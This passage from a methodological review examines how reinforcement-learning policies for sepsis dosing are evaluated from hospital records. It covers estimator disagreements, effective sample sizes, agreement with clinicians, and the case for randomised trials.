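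Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*. They noticed that studies of sepsis dosing use different estimators, rewards and descriptions of the patient, and that many omit simple baselines, such as a random policy or one that imitates clinicians. Readers therefore can't tell whether a new algorithm is better or whether its developers chose a test that favors it. Luo and colleagues varied these choices in more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on one sepsis dataset.

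The algorithms' results changed significantly with the estimator and the reward. Under some combinations, a random policy scored higher than the trained ones. The estimator may be too poor to detect a terrible policy, so these scores don't show that random doses are as good as learned ones. If so, an evaluator can't use that estimator to approve a good policy either.

Luo and colleagues mostly prepared the data as Komorowski and colleagues had, but they also made some corrections. They removed one input, the fluid given in the current four hours, because it was part of the action the policy was supposed to choose, and a policy given this input can easily match the clinician's dose. They excluded patients whose records had gaps, since the earlier preparation treated the steps on either side of a gap as consecutive. They also replaced survival at 90 days with survival to discharge, which depends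 more directly on the treatment.

### Three evaluations from 2026

Despite these warnings, some researchers treat agreement with clinicians as evidence of a policy's quality. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, modified implicit Q-learning by lowering the reward for logged state-action pairs that are far from their neighbours. The modified algorithm matched the clinicians' actions less often than the standard one overall (64.2% vs. 68.7%), but more often in the last few steps of each stay (86.4% vs. 75.0%). Wanjari counts the closer match in those last steps as a sign of better and safer treatment.

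Wanjari reasons that if the patient survived, the final treatment probably worked, and if the patient died, the clinicians were responding to a crisis. He therefore counts copying the clinicians as a success in either case. But sometimes the clinicians' final action was to withdraw treatment from a dying patient, and matching that decision doesn't show that a policy can help patients survive. Ren and Liao cite studies in which staff withdrew life-sustaining treatment from between 0% and 84% of the patients who died in intensive care.

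Wanjari's other measures have similar limits. The modified policy's own critic gives its actions a slightly higher value than the clinicians', but evaluators have most reason to distrust this comparison. The two algorithms' critics also learned from different rewards, so their scores aren't on the same scale. The safety measures are the average distance from the clinicians' doses and the agreement on extreme actions. If the sickest patients accounted for 2% of decisions, a policy that gave them nothing would lose at most two percentage points of overall agreement, less than the difference between the two algorithms.

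*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses simulation instead. The policy learns from about 85,000 steps in the records of 5,000 patients and is scored on 50 simulated runs that start from the conditions of patients held out of training. Nobody can treat those patients again, so the runs require a model of how patients respond, and a model learned from hospital records has the same gaps as the records.

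*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of the three evaluations because it includes diagnostics that undermine its own estimates. In the system it evaluates, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, and a separate critic picks one. The evaluation uses a doubly robust estimator and FQE on data from 500 held-out patients. Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time.

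| Policy | Doubly robust | FQE | Effective sample size (of 500) | Clipped ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as modelled | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 | 0% |
| New policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Critic's favourite among all 25 actions | 0.931 | 0.684 | 1.1 | 92% |
| Simple imitation of clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| AI Clinician's approach with a neural network | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 | 18% |
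| Random | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 | 0.8% |

The main result is the new policy's estimated advantage of 0.214 over the clinicians, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. FQE also gives the new policy a higher estimated value. Pei and colleagues consider agreement between the two estimators more informative than either alone, because extreme weights can distort the first estimate and extrapolation can distort FQE.

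The last two columns of the table weaken this case considerably. By the end of the stay, when the only reward arrives, the effective sample size is 1.9 patients, and one patient carries about two-thirds of the total weight. The clipped ratios are those the researchers capped because the clinician's action was more than 20 times as likely under one policy as under the other. This happened at almost half the steps for the new policy.

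Some of the doubly robust estimates are wrong. No policy can score below −1, but the random one gets −1.498. A policy trained only to imitate clinicians scores more than a point below them, while FQE scores it slightly above them. FQE also scores the neural-network version of the AI Clinician's approach above the clinicians, while the doubly robust estimator scores it far below. The two methods can therefore give opposite results on whether a policy is better than current practice. When their results match, they are only partly independent evidence, because the doubly robust estimator starts from FQE's predictions.

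The known outcomes of the clinicians' patients provide another check on FQE. Mortality in the test set was 15.2% and the average record had about ten steps, which puts the clinicians' true value near 0.64. FQE's estimate of 0.567 is about 0.07 too low, an error more than half the size of the 0.118 advantage it reports for the new policy. The same error might affect both policies and cancel out, but nothing in the data guarantees that.

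Pei and colleagues then tried a stricter evaluation on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. They blended each policy with the clinicians' behaviour until, on validation patients, the effective sample size was at least 10% and no patient held more than 10% of the weight. The estimated advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The stricter evaluation may not explain the whole drop, because the second hospital had sicker patients and the policy there chose only vasopressors. Blending made the estimates more trustworthy mainly by making the policies more like current practice, which also left less difference to measure. After blending, even the random policy scored 0.330, the same as the clinicians.

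Pei and colleagues state these limits and say that the system needs prospective evaluation on new patients before any clinical use. Publishing the diagnostics is an improvement, because a reader who saw only the 0.214 and its narrow interval would probably think the result was reliable.

### What the proponents can answer

The case for continuing this work is stronger than the faults of particular evaluations suggest. Treatment for sepsis varies widely between clinicians, and Komorowski and colleagues cite consistent evidence that poor decisions lead to worse outcomes, so the records probably contain both better and worse practices. Gottesman and colleagues argue that ignoring such records would be like telling a clinician never to learn from other clinicians. They want policies that help clinicians imitate the best doctors at their best, and they don't expect an algorithm to discover a remarkable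 treatment that nobody tried.

Restricting the policy to common treatments addresses the objection about untried ones, and would have prevented the recommendation to leave the sickest patients untreated. It doesn't help when a common treatment looks good because healthier patients receive it. This happened in the stroke-registry study, where the estimated gain disappeared once the researcher adjusted for the patients' prognosis.

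External validation answers the objection that the AI Clinician's score was specific to one hospital's records. But clinicians everywhere give more vasopressor to patients who look worse, so an estimator that fails to separate the effect of treatment from the effect of severity will be biased in the same way at each new hospital.

Proponents also point out that the system would only advise, and Komorowski and colleagues expect physicians to keep making the final judgement. A clinician would notice an absurd recommendation, such as to stop treating a patient in shock, but would be less likely to catch bad advice that looks reasonable. When clinicians gave less vasopressor than the AI Clinician recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, about the width of one of its dose levels. A clinician might well accept a change of that size without being able to tell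 whether it was right.

Researchers can study, without risk to patients, how clinicians respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 24 patient scenarios taken from the records. In some, the AI Clinician's fluid and vasopressor doses were both close to those that real clinicians had given, and in others only one of them was. An experiment like this can measure how far advice shifts a prescription, but not whether the shift is good for the patient.

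Sepsis alerts warn that a patient may be developing sepsis but leave the treatment to staff. Bedside evidence on these alerts shows how much can depend on testing in practice. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports on TREWS, an alert system that researchers followed prospectively through more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. This is encouraging, but the patients whose alerts went unanswered may have differed in other ways. The same problem arises when operators accept advice mostly in easy cases. A second system, the Epic Sepsis Model, was already in wide use when independent researchers found that it caught only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

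A dosing policy would also have to work with live data. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their policy used some laboratory results before clinicians could have seen them. Running the policy in shadow mode would show how much its recommendations change when those results arrive late.

No reanalysis of the records can settle the remaining objections. Clinicians act on things they see at the bedside that the records don't capture, decisions to withdraw care often go unrecorded, and very few patients receive treatment that matches a new policy's recommendations for a whole stay. A randomised trial addresses all three problems because patients are assigned at random to have their clinicians see the policy's advice or not.

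The size of such a trial depends on how much one trusts the off-policy estimate. If the AI Clinician could cut mortality from 16.4% to about 8%, a trial with roughly 230 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. For the same chance of detecting a more believable reduction of two percentage points, the trial would need about 5,100 patients in each group.
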